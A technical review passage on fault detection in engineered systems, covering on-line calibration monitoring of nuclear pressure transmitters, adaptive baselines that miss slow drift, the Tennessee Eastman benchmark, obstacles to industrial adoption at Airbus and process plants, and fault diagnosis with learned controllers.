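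AMS's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) describes the procedure. An analyst calculates the deviations during startup, for each month of operation and during shutdown. A transmitter gets a manual check at the next outage if it exceeds its limit most of the time, and no check if it never does. If it exceeds its limit once or twice, the analyst has to decide whether it needs a check, and AMS recommends one in case of doubt. At the British plant Sizewell B, one of four level transmitters was outside its limit during startup in 2013, in all 17 monthly results and during shutdown in 2014. This case was easy to judge because the error was there from the start.

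Agreement during normal operation doesn't guarantee agreement in an emergency. Suppose a transmitter's output rises 4 percent too steeply but is correct at the middle of its range, where the plant normally operates. If the reactor is set to shut down at 75 percent of the range, the transmitter will be wrong by 1 percent of its range at that point. Startup and shutdown data cover more of the range, but not always enough. The NRC's draft requires plants to keep calibrating a transmitter on a fixed schedule if they can't show that it is accurate over the part of the range they haven't observed.

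### Why slow faults are hard to detect

Healthy transmitters never agree exactly, so the limit has to allow for their ordinary differences. A sudden error larger than this allowance shows up immediately, but a slow drift stays within it for a long time, looking the same as a harmless difference between instruments.

If all the transmitters in a group drift together, their deviations stay at zero. On the two Airbus flights, the working sensor's reading still differed from those of the frozen vanes that outvoted it, but here no reading would differ from the rest. Engineers could detect such a drift with a model that estimates each measurement from measurements of other quantities, such as a pressure from temperatures and flows. They can fit this model to past plant data without knowing the physics.

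However, a fitted model can spread one sensor's error to its estimates of others. Suppose three measurements normally rise and fall together, and the model estimates each as the average of the other two. If the first sensor drifts up by 1, the estimates for the other two each rise by 0.5. The residuals are 1, -0.5 and -0.5, and with a threshold of 0.4 all three sensors appear faulty. The largest residual still identifies the faulty sensor in this example, but it might not if the three sensors had different thresholds or the model weighted them unequally.

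The plant can change too. If a heat exchanger slowly fouls, the old relation between temperature and flow no longer holds, and the residual grows even though every sensor is accurate. Engineers may keep updating the model with new data to avoid false alarms from such changes.

### A baseline that keeps learning

Let y be a transmitter's reading and b the baseline, the reading that the monitor expects under steady conditions. At each step, the monitor moves the baseline a tenth of the way toward the reading:

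r(k) = y(k) - b(k), b(k+1) = b(k) + 0.1r(k)

Now suppose the true pressure is constant but the reading drifts up by 0.01 per step. The residual follows

r(k+1) = 0.9r(k) + 0.01

The residual reaches 0.065 after ten steps and 0.088 after 20, then settles at 0.1, where the baseline rises as fast as the reading. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor never raises an alarm, even though the transmitter is wrong by 10 after 1,000 steps.

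In general, the settled residual is the drift rate divided by the update rate, so this monitor can detect only drifts faster than 0.03 per step. With an update rate of 0.02, the residual would rise toward 0.5 and cross the threshold after 46 steps, but a drift of 0.005 per step would settle at 0.25 and go undetected. With any update rate above zero, the monitor will miss some drift. Engineers sometimes stop the learning during an alarm, but that doesn't help here because the drift doesn't trigger one.

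A dynamics model that keeps learning has the same weakness. If the heated vessel gradually retains more heat, a monitor that keeps re-estimating its coefficient can track the change from 0.9 to 0.95 while its residuals stay small. The monitor's predictions are still good, but the proof that assumed 0.9 no longer applies. Comparing the current estimate with 0.9 would reveal the change.

### Three remedies and their costs

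The table compares the learning baseline with three alternatives, using the same drift of 0.01 per step, the same threshold of 0.3 and no noise.

| Method | When it detects the drift | Error by then |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with an update rate of 0.1 | never | unlimited |
| Frozen baseline | after about 30 steps | 0.3 |
| Learning baseline compared with its own value 100 steps earlier | after about 40 steps | 0.4 |
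| Check against an independent standard every 100 steps | at the next check | up to 1 |

Residuals measured against a frozen baseline include harmless changes as well as drift. If maintenance raises the healthy reading by 0.2, an upward drift will trigger an alarm after only 10 steps and a downward one after 50. Someone then has to decide whether to reset the baseline, which would also remove any accumulated drift from the residual.

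The long-window test still allows the baseline to adapt to short changes. A CUSUM test on the residuals would work in much the same way, because each baseline step is a tenth of the residual, so the sum of 100 residuals is ten times the distance the baseline has moved. The long-window test can't detect drifts slower than 0.003 per step, because these move the baseline by less than 0.3 in 100 steps. It also can't tell a slow change in the plant from a slow change in the sensor.

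A technician can tell drift from model error by applying a known pressure to the transmitter and checking its reading against an independent standard. But on-line monitoring was meant to reduce this kind of manual calibration. AMS quotes an analysis in which operator errors during an outage left about 5 percent of Sizewell B's transmitters needing another calibration within a couple of months. The standard can also be inaccurate.

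### Experience at Sizewell B

Sizewell B's engineers compared on-line monitoring with manual calibration for two fuel cycles. After the next cycle, they began using the monitoring to postpone calibrations. According to EPRI's *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (2006), 80 percent of the transmitters they evaluated had stayed within calibration. They postponed the calibration of 70 percent and checked the other 10 percent as a precaution. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, expected savings of $5 million per cycle by the end of the project, mainly from shorter outages.

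An article from the American Nuclear Society describes the later practice, in which the plant calibrates the transmitters that the software flags and one more from each redundant group, in case the whole group has drifted.

The NRC's draft summarizes how the two methods compared at Sizewell B:

- In 81.8 percent of calibrations, they gave the same result.
- In 17.7 percent, the software flagged a transmitter that needed no adjustment.
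- In about 0.5 percent, the software missed a transmitter that the manual check found to be out of calibration.

The unnecessary flags did little harm, because those transmitters only received the check they would have had anyway. The 0.5 percent is harder to interpret, because it is a share of all calibrations and most transmitters were healthy. If one transmitter in ten had needed adjustment, the software would have missed about one in 20 of the faulty ones. AMS separately reports 11 misses among 921 transmitters between 2005 and 2020 and concludes that the method fails in about 1 percent of cases. If one in ten of those transmitters had needed adjustment, the method would have missed about one in eight of the faulty ones.

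AMS also quotes an EPRI analysis of 12 misses in the first three cycles, although the later tally lists only 11 for the whole period to 2020. The later tally may omit some cases that engineers had explained, but AMS doesn't reconcile the figures. In all 12 cases, the transmitter had exceeded its upper calibration limit. If each error were equally likely to be high or low, all 12 would fall in the same direction about once in 2,000 times. EPRI suggested that the test equipment might have been biased, which would mean the transmitters were more accurate than the tests implied. The transmitters might instead have drifted together, which comparing them with each other could not reveal. EPRI found explanations for 11 of the 12 cases, and the NRC's reviewers saw no evidence of shared drift.

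### What the NRC approved

The NRC first approved on-line monitoring in 2000, subject to 14 conditions, but no American utility used the approval. According to Shumaker's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, the industry found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive. AMS, where Shumaker works, then submitted a new method. In September 2021, NRC project manager Holonich confirmed in *-A Verification of AMS Topical Report AMS-TR-0720R2* that the method was acceptable within the limits of the agency's evaluation of 11 August.

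The draft of that evaluation gives each plant five tasks:

- Propose changes to its technical specifications, the operating rules that set the calibration schedule.
- Attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show that another device in the circuit caused it.
- If it no longer tests how fast its transmitters respond, check whether the reason for dropping those tests still holds.
- Explain how it will limit the time a group can go without any manual calibration.
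- State whether it will use AMS's method for setting the drift limits or its own.

The method covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters that work by sensing pressure. It compares redundant transmitters using simple averaging and a parity-space method. AMS stated in its response that plants need separate approval to use physical models or models fitted to data. In 2021, the NRC therefore accepted a refined comparison of duplicate sensors, but not the model-based methods that could detect drift shared by all the duplicates.

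Drift monitoring can detect 31 of the 35 known ways these transmitters fail. The other four involve thickened fluid or blocked holes inside the transmitter, which mainly slow its response. To find such faults, AMS samples the signal up to 2,000 times a second and analyzes its natural fluctuations, since a slow transmitter smooths out the fast ones. In examples from Sizewell B and the American plant Farley, a blocked sensing line had increased a transmitter's response time from less than half a second to more than ten seconds.

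### The evidence against shared drift

The approval depends largely on evidence that transmitters drift independently. AMS cites three main sets of calibration records:

| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 1,139 instruments at 18 US plants, 1975 to 1996 | Drift up and down equally likely; redundant transmitters did not tend to drift together |
| Pressurized water reactor owners | More than 20,000 records from 41 reactors, 2000 to 2010 | Drift typically random; most transmitters showed no drift that grew with time |
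| Sizewell B's operator | Records from 1995 to 2001 | Drift small, with evidence that its direction was random |

These data are strong evidence about ordinary drift but weaker evidence about a rare shared cause, such as a manufacturing defect in a new batch. AMS itself conducted the second study.

As a safeguard, AMS sets a "backstop", the longest time that a group can go without a manual check of at least one transmitter. For n transmitters, it calculates the probability that all of them need adjustment in the same direction:

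P = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_n) / 2^(n-1)

Here p_i is the share of past checks in which technicians adjusted transmitter i. The maximum interval is then

T = T₀(P_max/P)²

where T₀ is the usual interval and P_max the largest acceptable probability. The square comes from an assumption that the probability grows with the square root of time. In AMS's example, technicians adjusted three transmitters in 6, 5 and 4 of 12 checks each, so P is 0.0173. With P_max at 0.05 and T₀ at 18 months, the backstop is 150 months, or 12.5 years.

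Multiplying the separate probabilities assumes that the transmitters drift independently, so the formula gives how often they would drift together by coincidence. The backstop, however, is supposed to protect against drift from a common cause. If a common cause had a 2 percent chance of affecting all three transmitters in 18 months, P would be about 0.037 and the backstop would fall to 2.7 years.

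For one group of four containment-pressure transmitters, the formula gives a maximum interval of 2.4 million years. AMS doesn't allow a backstop longer than the period covered by the plant's calibration records, which reduces this to 19.5 years. The limit matters far more than the calculation here. At the same reactor, technicians had adjusted three steam-generator level transmitters in 22 of 23 checks, so one of the three still needs a check every cycle. (Technicians sometimes adjust a transmitter that is within its limits, which makes the calculated backstop shorter.)

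### Which plants use it

According to AMS, Vogtle Units 1 and 2 in Georgia were the first reactors to use the 2021 approval. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* lists a meeting on 13 September 2022 to discuss the proposal from their operator, Southern Nuclear. The operator has since reported that the monitoring program is in place. By about May 2025, AMS counted six reactor units with approval and applications for 11 more. This is a vendor's count, but it suggests that the 2021 conditions were easier to meet than those of 2000.

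### Faults that a controller hides

Chemical engineers study faint faults on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant based on a process of the Eastman Chemical Company. *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism for Fault Detection* (2024) describes a dataset with 52 variables, most of them sampled every three minutes, and 21 faults. Three of the faults are known to be hard to detect. Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of one feed, fault 9 is a random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking cooling-water valve.

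*Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) cites earlier findings that these faults cause no observable change in the mean, variance or higher-order statistics of the data. One likely reason is the plant's control system. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a class of "controllable" faults that the controllers compensate for, so the process state hardly changes.

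In the heated vessel example, if damaged insulation lowers the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.85, a controller can hold the vessel at 10 degrees by raising the heating from 1 to 1.5. The temperature reading doesn't change, so only a monitor that also tracks the heating can detect the damage. In the Tennessee Eastman data, the three faults are so small that even the controllers' commands apparently change little beyond the noise. Drift is easier to detect in the nuclear plants because other transmitters measure the same pressure as the drifting one.

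Reports of high detection rates on this benchmark often leave out the three hard faults, 3, 9 and 15. *Explainability* (2021) reports a detection accuracy of 96.43 percent for a neural network with those faults excluded. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* calls leaving them out the "common rule". A method that detects 17 faults in 96 percent of samples and the other three in 5 percent averages about 82 percent over all 20.

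A high detection rate on the three faults would not be enough either, because, as on the Linköping engine, it means little without the false-alarm rate on new healthy data. A detector that raises an alarm on 40 percent of healthy samples will also raise one on about 40 percent of the samples from a fault that has no effect on the data.

*Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that the three faults produce similar but not identical responses. Principal component analysis, which looks for departures from the usual correlations between variables, can detect them when combined with CUSUM, but only long after they begin. A small shift takes many samples to distinguish from noise. If a fault shifts a signal by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and the samples are independent, it takes 900 samples, or 45 hours of data, for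 the shift to equal three standard deviations of the average.

A neural network trained on labeled examples of fault 3 might need less time, because it can learn that fault's pattern. It could also learn accidental features of the training runs, as some networks apparently did on the Linköping engine. Testing it on new simulation runs with different operating conditions would help show which it had learned. Even a network that passed would have learned only the faults in its training data, whereas a nuclear operator also has to detect drifts that nobody has recorded.

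## Why industry adopted little of the theory

By 2021, when the NRC accepted a refined way of comparing duplicate transmitters, engineers had been publishing model-based methods for half a century, but few of the methods had reached working machines. Zolghadri (2013), in *The Challenge of Advanced Model-Based FDIR Techniques for Aerospace Systems*, counted about 4,000 papers on fault detection across all of engineering in the previous decade, but called the use of modern methods on aircraft and spacecraft in service "extremely limited."

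Most of the published explanations come from a small group of people. Ali Zolghadri, of the University of Bordeaux, developed monitors with Airbus. Philippe Goupil of Airbus commented on Zolghadri's paper, organized a 2012 workshop in Toulouse with Marcos, and also wrote about the same obstacles. They write from firsthand experience and say so. But because they worked together on the same projects, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had not worked together.

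### What existing monitors already do

One explanation is that aircraft makers had little need for anything new. Take a runaway, in which a control surface moves without a command and may not stop until it reaches the end of its travel. Airbus's flight computers have one channel that commands the surface and another that monitors it. According to Zolghadri, the monitoring channel calculates

r = i - K(u - y)

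where i is the measured current to the actuator, u the commanded position as the monitoring channel calculates it, y the measured position and K the gain of the control loop. The computer raises an alarm if r stays above a threshold for a set time. This is already a model-based residual, although the model is a single number. Zolghadri says it covers enough faults and causes no false alarms. A replacement has to detect faults sooner or at a smaller size without becoming less reliable, and the improvement has to justify several years of testing.

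Many early papers argued that equations would replace heavy, expensive duplicate hardware. Zolghadri considers this argument misleading for aerospace. An equation can show that an actuator has failed, but it can't move the control surface, so the aircraft needs a second actuator anyway. The argument works better for sensors, because a calculated value can replace a reading, as it did on the F100.

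Duplicate sensors do not protect against every fault, as the two Airbus flights with frozen vanes showed. Goupil, Dayre and Brot (2014), in *From theory to flight tests*, give an example based on flight data in which two of three airspeed readings go wrong together. A vote among the three would have produced a wrong airspeed. Given two calculated airspeeds as well, the software selected the one good sensor. Goupil and colleagues also argue that current practice would make future aircraft heavier and more expensive.

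### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, the limit Els gives for oscillatory failures. Even if the monitor detects every fault, it raises 100 false alarms for each correct one, so better detection can't bring the share of false alarms below about 99 percent.

| One false alarm per | False alarms per real fault | Share of alarms that are false |
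|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 100 | 99% |
| 1 million hours | 10 | 91% |
| 10 million hours | 1 | 50% |
| 100 million hours | 0.1 | 9% |

If an independent second check rejects 99 of every 100 false alarms and keeps the real ones, half of the remaining alarms are real. A second check that uses the same faulty model would reject far fewer false alarms.

Goupil and colleagues require the probability that a fault occurs and goes undetected to be below 1 in a billion per flight hour. If the fault occurs once in 10 million hours, the monitor may miss one fault in 100. Engineers can support that figure with 95 percent confidence if the monitor detects every one of about 300 representative faults inserted in a simulator. The false-alarm limit is much harder to support because it takes the 300,000 hours of healthy operation calculated for the oscillation monitor. Airbus flew a new monitor for jammed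 control surfaces for only 70 hours, on 15 A380 flights. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to be cautious about a new method, even if it has done well in every test so far.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on the response to it. On an airliner, a false alarm leaves a control surface without its backup actuator, and technicians have to look for a fault that doesn't exist. With one monitor per aircraft, a fleet of 500 aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would have 20 false alarms a year and one real fault every five years. With 20 monitors per aircraft, the number of false alarms would rise to 400 a year. Goupil and colleagues warn that a lack of robustness could seriously hurt an airline's profits, but they give no figure.

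The most expensive response to an alarm in a plant is to stop production. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) puts the output of a chemical reactor at tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, an eight-hour stop loses about $27,000 of output. Sending a technician to look costs far less, but so many alarms can arrive that staff stop taking them seriously. With 10,000 sensors and one false alarm per sensor each year, a control room gets about 27 false alarms a day. Enbridge's staff had become used to harmless alarms before the Marshall rupture.

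A high share of false alarms can be acceptable. If 100 of every 101 alarms are false, responding to all of them is worthwhile when ignoring a real fault costs more than 100 times as much as responding to a false alarm.

### Certification and computing limits

Marcos summarizes the industrial view at the Toulouse workshop as "No certification, no flight!!!" Flight-control software has to meet the strictest standard for onboard software, which includes having someone other than the programmer verify the code. Airbus engineers draw each function as a diagram, using a small set of approved blocks such as adders and filters, and a tool turns the diagram into code. Multiplying a 5-by-4 matrix by a vector, which takes one block in ordinary design software, takes 20 multiplications and 15 additions in Airbus's diagrams. For a Kalman filter with ten states, computing APAᵀ, one term in the update of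 its error statistics, takes 2,000 multiplications. Goupil and colleagues add that flight computers may not run methods that solve an optimization problem during flight.

Processor capacity seems to be a smaller obstacle than this suggests. Zolghadri describes a newer runaway monitor that predicts the surface position as

ŷ(k) = b u(k-d) + a y(k-1)

where u is the command, d a fixed delay and y the measured position. The monitor keeps re-estimating a and b. During a runaway, the surface ignores the command, so the best prediction uses only the previous position and b falls to zero. The monitor needed about 0.1 percent of the flight computer's capacity. That was 4.5 times as much as the existing monitor, but ten of them would still need only 1 percent. Some of the ADDSAFE designs needed far more, so computing limits exclude particular designs, not the whole approach.

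This monitor raised no false alarms on Airbus's actuator bench. Zolghadri compares its speed with that of the existing monitor in 16 combinations of fault type, runaway speed and flight phase. The new monitor was faster in 11, equally fast in four and slower in one.

It can estimate b only while the command varies, and Goupil and colleagues note that the control surfaces may hardly move for hours on a long flight. A pilot can also reset a flight computer in the air, and the monitor must then restart quickly. Zolghadri says rare and extreme situations like these determine whether a design passes testing, and that many academic designs perform poorly in them. The problems in the first ADDSAFE bench tests and the false alarms in RECONFIGURE support his claims.

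Certification is an even greater obstacle for controllers that change after a fault. Zolghadri points out that a detector only observes the aircraft and can't make it unstable, while changing the control laws may require a new certification campaign even for normal flight. He adds that the detector's advantage depends on how the system responds to an alarm, as the loss of Hitomi later showed.

### Settings, reuse and secrecy

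A manufacturer wants to use the same monitor on an elevator and an aileron, and then on the next aircraft type. Its engineers, who didn't invent the method, have to adapt the monitor each time. Zolghadri argues that a simple method they can adjust properly may work better than a complex one they can't. At the workshop, industrial participants asked for step-by-step design procedures and settings with a physical meaning. Airbus still considered the ADDSAFE methods quite complex at the end of the project. A single test campaign could involve up to 20 engineers.

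The methods that got furthest at Airbus made only small changes to the existing monitors. For the A350's oscillation monitor, engineers added the nonlinear filter to the A380's method, and Goupil and colleagues report that this halved the smallest detectable oscillation. For jammed surfaces, they put a Kalman filter with two settings between the existing residual and decision logic, which also let them halve the threshold. These successes fit the explanation about settings, but small changes are also easier to certify, so they can't show whether settings or certification is the larger obstacle.

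Academic participants at the workshop complained instead that they couldn't demonstrate their methods without detailed models, which companies keep secret because they took years and large investments to develop. Marcos finds industry often overprotective, but he also says academics tend to treat modeling as minor work and expect the company to fix any problem with the model. Airbus did give the ADDSAFE teams a detailed nonlinear simulation, and the RECONFIGURE teams a more accurate one. False alarms remained a problem in RECONFIGURE, so better access to models is not enough.

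Zolghadri also blames academic incentives. Universities reward publications, while turning a method into a product takes years and produces few papers. Samad and colleagues found that industry's share of attendance at events of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) fell from 19 percent in 2000–2002 to 14 percent in 2012–2014. The two groups were meeting less, but low attendance could as easily be a result of low adoption as a cause of it.

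### Process plants

Chemical plants and refineries can change their software more freely, so the theory should have spread faster there if certification were the main obstacle everywhere. It did for controllers: many refineries run model predictive control, which uses a model to plan commands several steps ahead, while airliners still fly with simpler controllers. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) cites one vendor with more than 1,000 installations, and also lists automatic fault detection among the process industries' high-impact successes.

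For fault detection in plants, the larger obstacle is probably the cost of building a model. Samad and colleagues explain that flight-control engineers can start from the equations of motion, but most process engineers have to fit their models to data. Each plant is also different, so its owner can't spread the cost over thousands of identical copies, as a car maker can.

A limit check needs only one number per signal, and an operator can see at once why it raised an alarm. Statistics fitted to plant data can find more, still without physical equations. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe normally rise and fall together, and a and b are their deviations from their averages. Principal component analysis finds from past data that healthy readings lie along the line a = b. It then measures the squared distance of each new pair from that line:

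(a - b)²/2

If both meters have limits of ±3, readings of 2 and -1 pass the limit checks, but their squared distance from the line of equal readings is 4.5, while a healthy pair's is close to zero. The calculation recovers a parity relation from data, but like other fitted models, it can fail when the plant changes.

Another statistical method, controller performance monitoring, is in use on a very large scale. Shah, Nohr and Patwardhan (2019) report that BASF applies it to more than 30,000 control loops at Ludwigshafen and more than 10,000 at Antwerp, and Saudi Aramco to about 15,000. A common measure in this field is the Harris index

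η = σ²_min/σ²

where σ² is the variance of the controlled quantity and σ²_min the smallest variance that any controller could achieve, given the delay in the loop. The engineer has to know only the delay, because software can estimate both variances from routine data. An index of 0.3 means that a better controller could in theory remove 70 percent of the variance. The cause may be a sticking valve, poor settings or a regular disturbance from elsewhere, so someone still has to investigate. But if a physical model took one day per loop to build, Ludwigshafen's loops alone would take about 130 working years.

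These figures show that statistical monitoring is common at two large companies, but they don't count the plants that tried physical models and rejected them. The evidence that industry prefers simpler methods is therefore limited to sensible arguments and individual examples.

### Where the methods did enter service

The claim of limited adoption depends on what counts as the theory. Several industries compare measurements with calculated values every day.

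| Use | Method in service | Reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Consistency test on spare satellites | Required limits on undetected errors; the extra signals are free |
| Cars | Plausibility checks and a catalyst model | Legal duty; no sensor measures tailpipe emissions directly |
| Airbus control surfaces | Actuator model, later with a nonlinear filter | Lighter structure; fixed limits on size and duration of oscillations |
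| PW2037 engine | Simple formulas that choose between two sensors | No need for a third sensor |
| Oil pipelines | Balance of flow in and out | Legal duty; nobody can duplicate a pipeline |
| Nuclear transmitters | Comparison with the average of duplicates | Fewer calibrations and shorter outages |

In each case, the method meets a need that additional hardware could not meet as cheaply. A legal duty or a numerical requirement often helps, but neither is present in every case. The American pipeline rule, for example, sets no minimum leak size. These conditions also do not guarantee adoption. ADDSAFE had precise requirements and the prospect of a lighter structure, but designs that met the requirements in simulation still had to pass bench tests and certification.

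The table contains none of the H-infinity filters, unknown-input observers or sliding-mode observers from the later theory. The A350's nonlinear filter comes closest. Industry has therefore made little use of most of the newer designs, but it has adopted the basic idea of checking measurements against a model.

In March 2018, IFAC's industry committee asked its members to rate the impact of 16 control methods, and 66 of 77 replied (IFAC, 2019). The table shows five of the methods. PID control is the standard simple controller, robust control tolerates errors in the model, and adaptive control adjusts itself during operation.

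| Method | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Fault detection and identification | 48% | 17% | 78% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

Fault detection came sixth for current impact in the survey, well ahead of robust and adaptive control. This may not contradict Zolghadri, because the survey didn't separate model-based detection from statistical methods, and more than half of the respondents had worked in the process industries, compared with 14 in aerospace. H-infinity filters come from robust control, which only about a quarter of respondents rated highly, so their limited use may be part of robust control's limited impact in general. The ratings are also opinions, not counts of installations.

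The 78 percent forecast is hard to check because its deadline was either 2023 or 2028. IFAC says respondents were looking five years ahead, but the text of the article by Samad and colleagues gives ten years.

After Zolghadri's first account, a monitor he developed with Airbus entered service with the A350's first commercial flight on 15 January 2015 and has flown on the aircraft since, according to *Practical design considerations for successful industrial application of model-based fault detection techniques*. By 2026, Airbus was offering airlines a calculated backup airspeed, and American law required a calculated angle of attack on the 737 MAX. That law followed two crashes, so in this case accidents did more than better theory to bring a calculated signal into service.

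The obstacles in aircraft remained in 2022. In *The challenge of advanced FDI algorithms for aircraft systems*, Goupil and Zolghadri (2022) still asked what the "Achilles' heel" of academic methods was. They wrote that academics often underestimate the practical issues that determine whether a design passes final testing.

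## Controllers that rely on learned or assumed dynamics

An Airbus engineer who monitors an aircraft's elevator knows the equations of its actuator and has a list of the ways it can fail. A developer who trains a robot by reinforcement learning may not have equations for the robot or a list of its possible failures. The dynamics model may be a neural network fitted to recorded data, and the controller (called a policy in reinforcement learning) may also be a neural network.

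If only the policy is learned, the equations of residual methods stay the same, because an observer takes the command u as a known signal whether a formula or a neural network computed it. The policy does affect how much the residual can reveal, since it determines which states the system visits and which actuators it uses.

### Model error as a fault signal

Suppose the real system follows

x(k+1) = (A + ΔA)x(k) + (B + ΔB)u(k)

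while the observer still uses A and B. The difference acts like a fault signal

f(k) = ΔAx(k) + ΔBu(k)

and the estimation error follows e(k+1) = (A - LC)e(k) + f(k). The signal is the model error times the current state and input, so it disappears when both are zero, however wrong the model is. That is why the vessel's damaged insulation left no residual at room temperature. A weak heater likewise leaves none while it is off.

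Engineers call such faults multiplicative. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that treating them as ordinary added signals can make a solvable problem unsolvable. If one unknown number multiplies a command and two measurements, it turns into three unknown signals, too many for a system with two sensors. It is better to estimate the number itself. For the vessel, let a be the change in the coefficient 0.9 and b the change in the heater's gain. Without noise, the parity residual is

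y(k+1) - 0.9y(k) - u(k) = ay(k) + bu(k)

so linear regression can find a and b if they stay constant for a while. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a filter of this kind on a Renault test car that estimated a bias and a multiplicative fault together within 0.15 seconds.

The regression fails if y and u always change in proportion. A vessel with a coefficient of 0.8 settles at five times the commanded heating, and so does a healthy vessel whose heater delivers half the commanded heat. The operator can't distinguish these two faults from settled readings, no matter how many heating levels they try, but can distinguish them from readings taken just after a change in heating.

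Kant (2026) proves in *State Observers with Prescribed Output Error Bounds* that an observer's error stays bounded if the disturbance does. But if the vessel's coefficient is wrong by 0.05, treating f as a disturbance bounded by 0.6 assumes that the vessel stays within 12 degrees, which is what the safety proof was meant to establish. Kant's observer also resets its estimate whenever the residual reaches a chosen limit. The residual can never cross an alarm threshold above that limit, so a monitor would have to count the resets instead.

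### How feedback can hide a change

Suppose a controller keeps the vessel near room temperature by heating and cooling it, with u = -0.4x. According to the model, each step then multiplies the excess temperature by 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5. Suppose the vessel actually keeps 98 percent of its excess temperature at each step, and every command has 1.2 times its intended effect. The factor is then 0.98 - 1.2 × 0.4, which is still 0.5. Both numbers in the model are wrong, but the vessel behaves exactly as the model predicts, even when drafts disturb it. In general, under a controller u = -Kx, any change for which ΔA = ΔBK is hidden because it leaves the closed-loop behavior the same.

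The error matters as soon as the policy changes. According to the old model, a new policy u = -1.8x would multiply the temperature by -0.9 at each step, so the temperature swings would shrink toward zero. In the real vessel the factor is -1.18, so the swings grow without limit.

A learned model can contain this error from the start. Data recorded under u = -0.4x fit the pair 0.9 and 1 exactly as well as the pair 0.98 and 1.2, so a learning algorithm could produce either. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the training data are free of faults and that the input was persistently exciting, which means varied enough to reveal all the dynamics. A policy trained to run smoothly may not vary the input enough.

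*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) gives an example in which a feedback controller holds two outputs near 3 and 5. Reliable diagnosis was impossible from normal operation alone. With a small added input of limited energy, the algorithm identified the correct model after 400 time steps while the outputs stayed close to their targets.

Learned controllers can hide faults by compensating for them. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that keeps a quadcopter hovering on three propellers. A monitor that uses the motor commands could still detect the missing thrust, unless the policy learns to stop using the dead propeller. The command to that propeller would then be zero, and so would its contribution to ΔBu.

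### Active fault diagnosis

Active fault diagnosis adds a small test input v to the normal command, chosen so that the possible explanations predict different readings. Suppose the heated vessel has settled at a reading of 5 with heating of 1, and the operator lowers the heating to 0.5. The table gives the readings that three explanations predict.

| Steps after the change | Coefficient fell to 0.8 | Heater at half power | Thermometer 5 degrees low |
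|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 4.53 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 3.52 | 4.14 | 3.28 |
| 10 | 2.77 | 3.37 | 1.74 |

If random thermometer errors never exceed 0.1 degrees, two explanations can't both fit the same reading once their predictions differ by more than 0.2 degrees. Four steps are therefore enough to tell all three explanations apart.

To find the smallest suitable test, let ŷ_i be the reading and x_i the true temperature under explanation i, and let ε be the largest thermometer error. The problem is to minimize Σ v(k)² subject to two conditions:

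- |ŷ_i(k) - ŷ_j(k)| > 2ε at some step k, for every pair i and j
- x_i(k) ≤ 12 at every step k, for every i

The first condition makes the calculation hard because the permitted inputs don't form a convex set. A large enough change in either direction separates the explanations, but the small changes in between don't. The number of pairs of explanations also grows quickly, reaching 55 for ten faults and the healthy case. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) runs a set-based observer for each explanation and rejects the explanation's model when the observer's set of possible errors no longer contains zero. It chooses the observer gains and the test input together to reject wrong models sooner.

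The second condition can bring diagnosis into conflict with safety, because the test has to be safe under every explanation that might be true. Raising the heating to 2 would separate the three explanations one step sooner than lowering it to 0.5. But if the thermometer is at fault, the vessel is really at 10 degrees and would reach 12.7 by the third step. The operator would learn the cause only as the vessel passed its limit. Even lowering the heating could be unsafe if the fault isn't on the list.

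Sometimes a controller can stay safe without isolating the fault. Suppose a room's next temperature is 0.9 times its current temperature plus the heating, and it must not exceed 12. If two thermometers read 5 and 10, heating of up to 12 - 0.9 × 10 = 3 is safe whichever is right. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) describes a controller that keeps several state estimates, calculates a command from each and removes sensors that conflict. It then uses a barrier certificate, a function that proves the system stays in its safe region under a given dynamics model. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to serve as this function. Both methods protect against false readings, but they still depend on the dynamics model. In the thermometer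 example, if the coefficient were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the heating limit would be 2.5 instead of 3.

### What a learned model lacks

The DAMADICS valve came with a list of 19 faults, but there is no agreed list for a robot that walks through unfamiliar buildings. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a controller with an estimator network that predicts the type and severity of a fault and a policy network that adjusts to the prediction. Training both networks requires the true type and severity of each simulated fault. The estimator can therefore only output fault types its developers thought of, much like a filter bank that lacks the right model.

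A learned model also has no physical limit on its error. An engineer can measure the vessel's insulation to justify a range such as 85 to 95 percent. Limiting a neural network's error away from its training data requires an assumption about how fast the real and learned functions can change. Suppose the network's prediction is off by at most 0.1 degrees at the nearest recorded temperature, and neither function changes by more than one degree for each degree of input. Two degrees away, the error could be 4.1 degrees, because the functions could each change by two degrees in opposite directions. Guaranteed bounds like those for the Airbus actuator would then be too wide to detect much.

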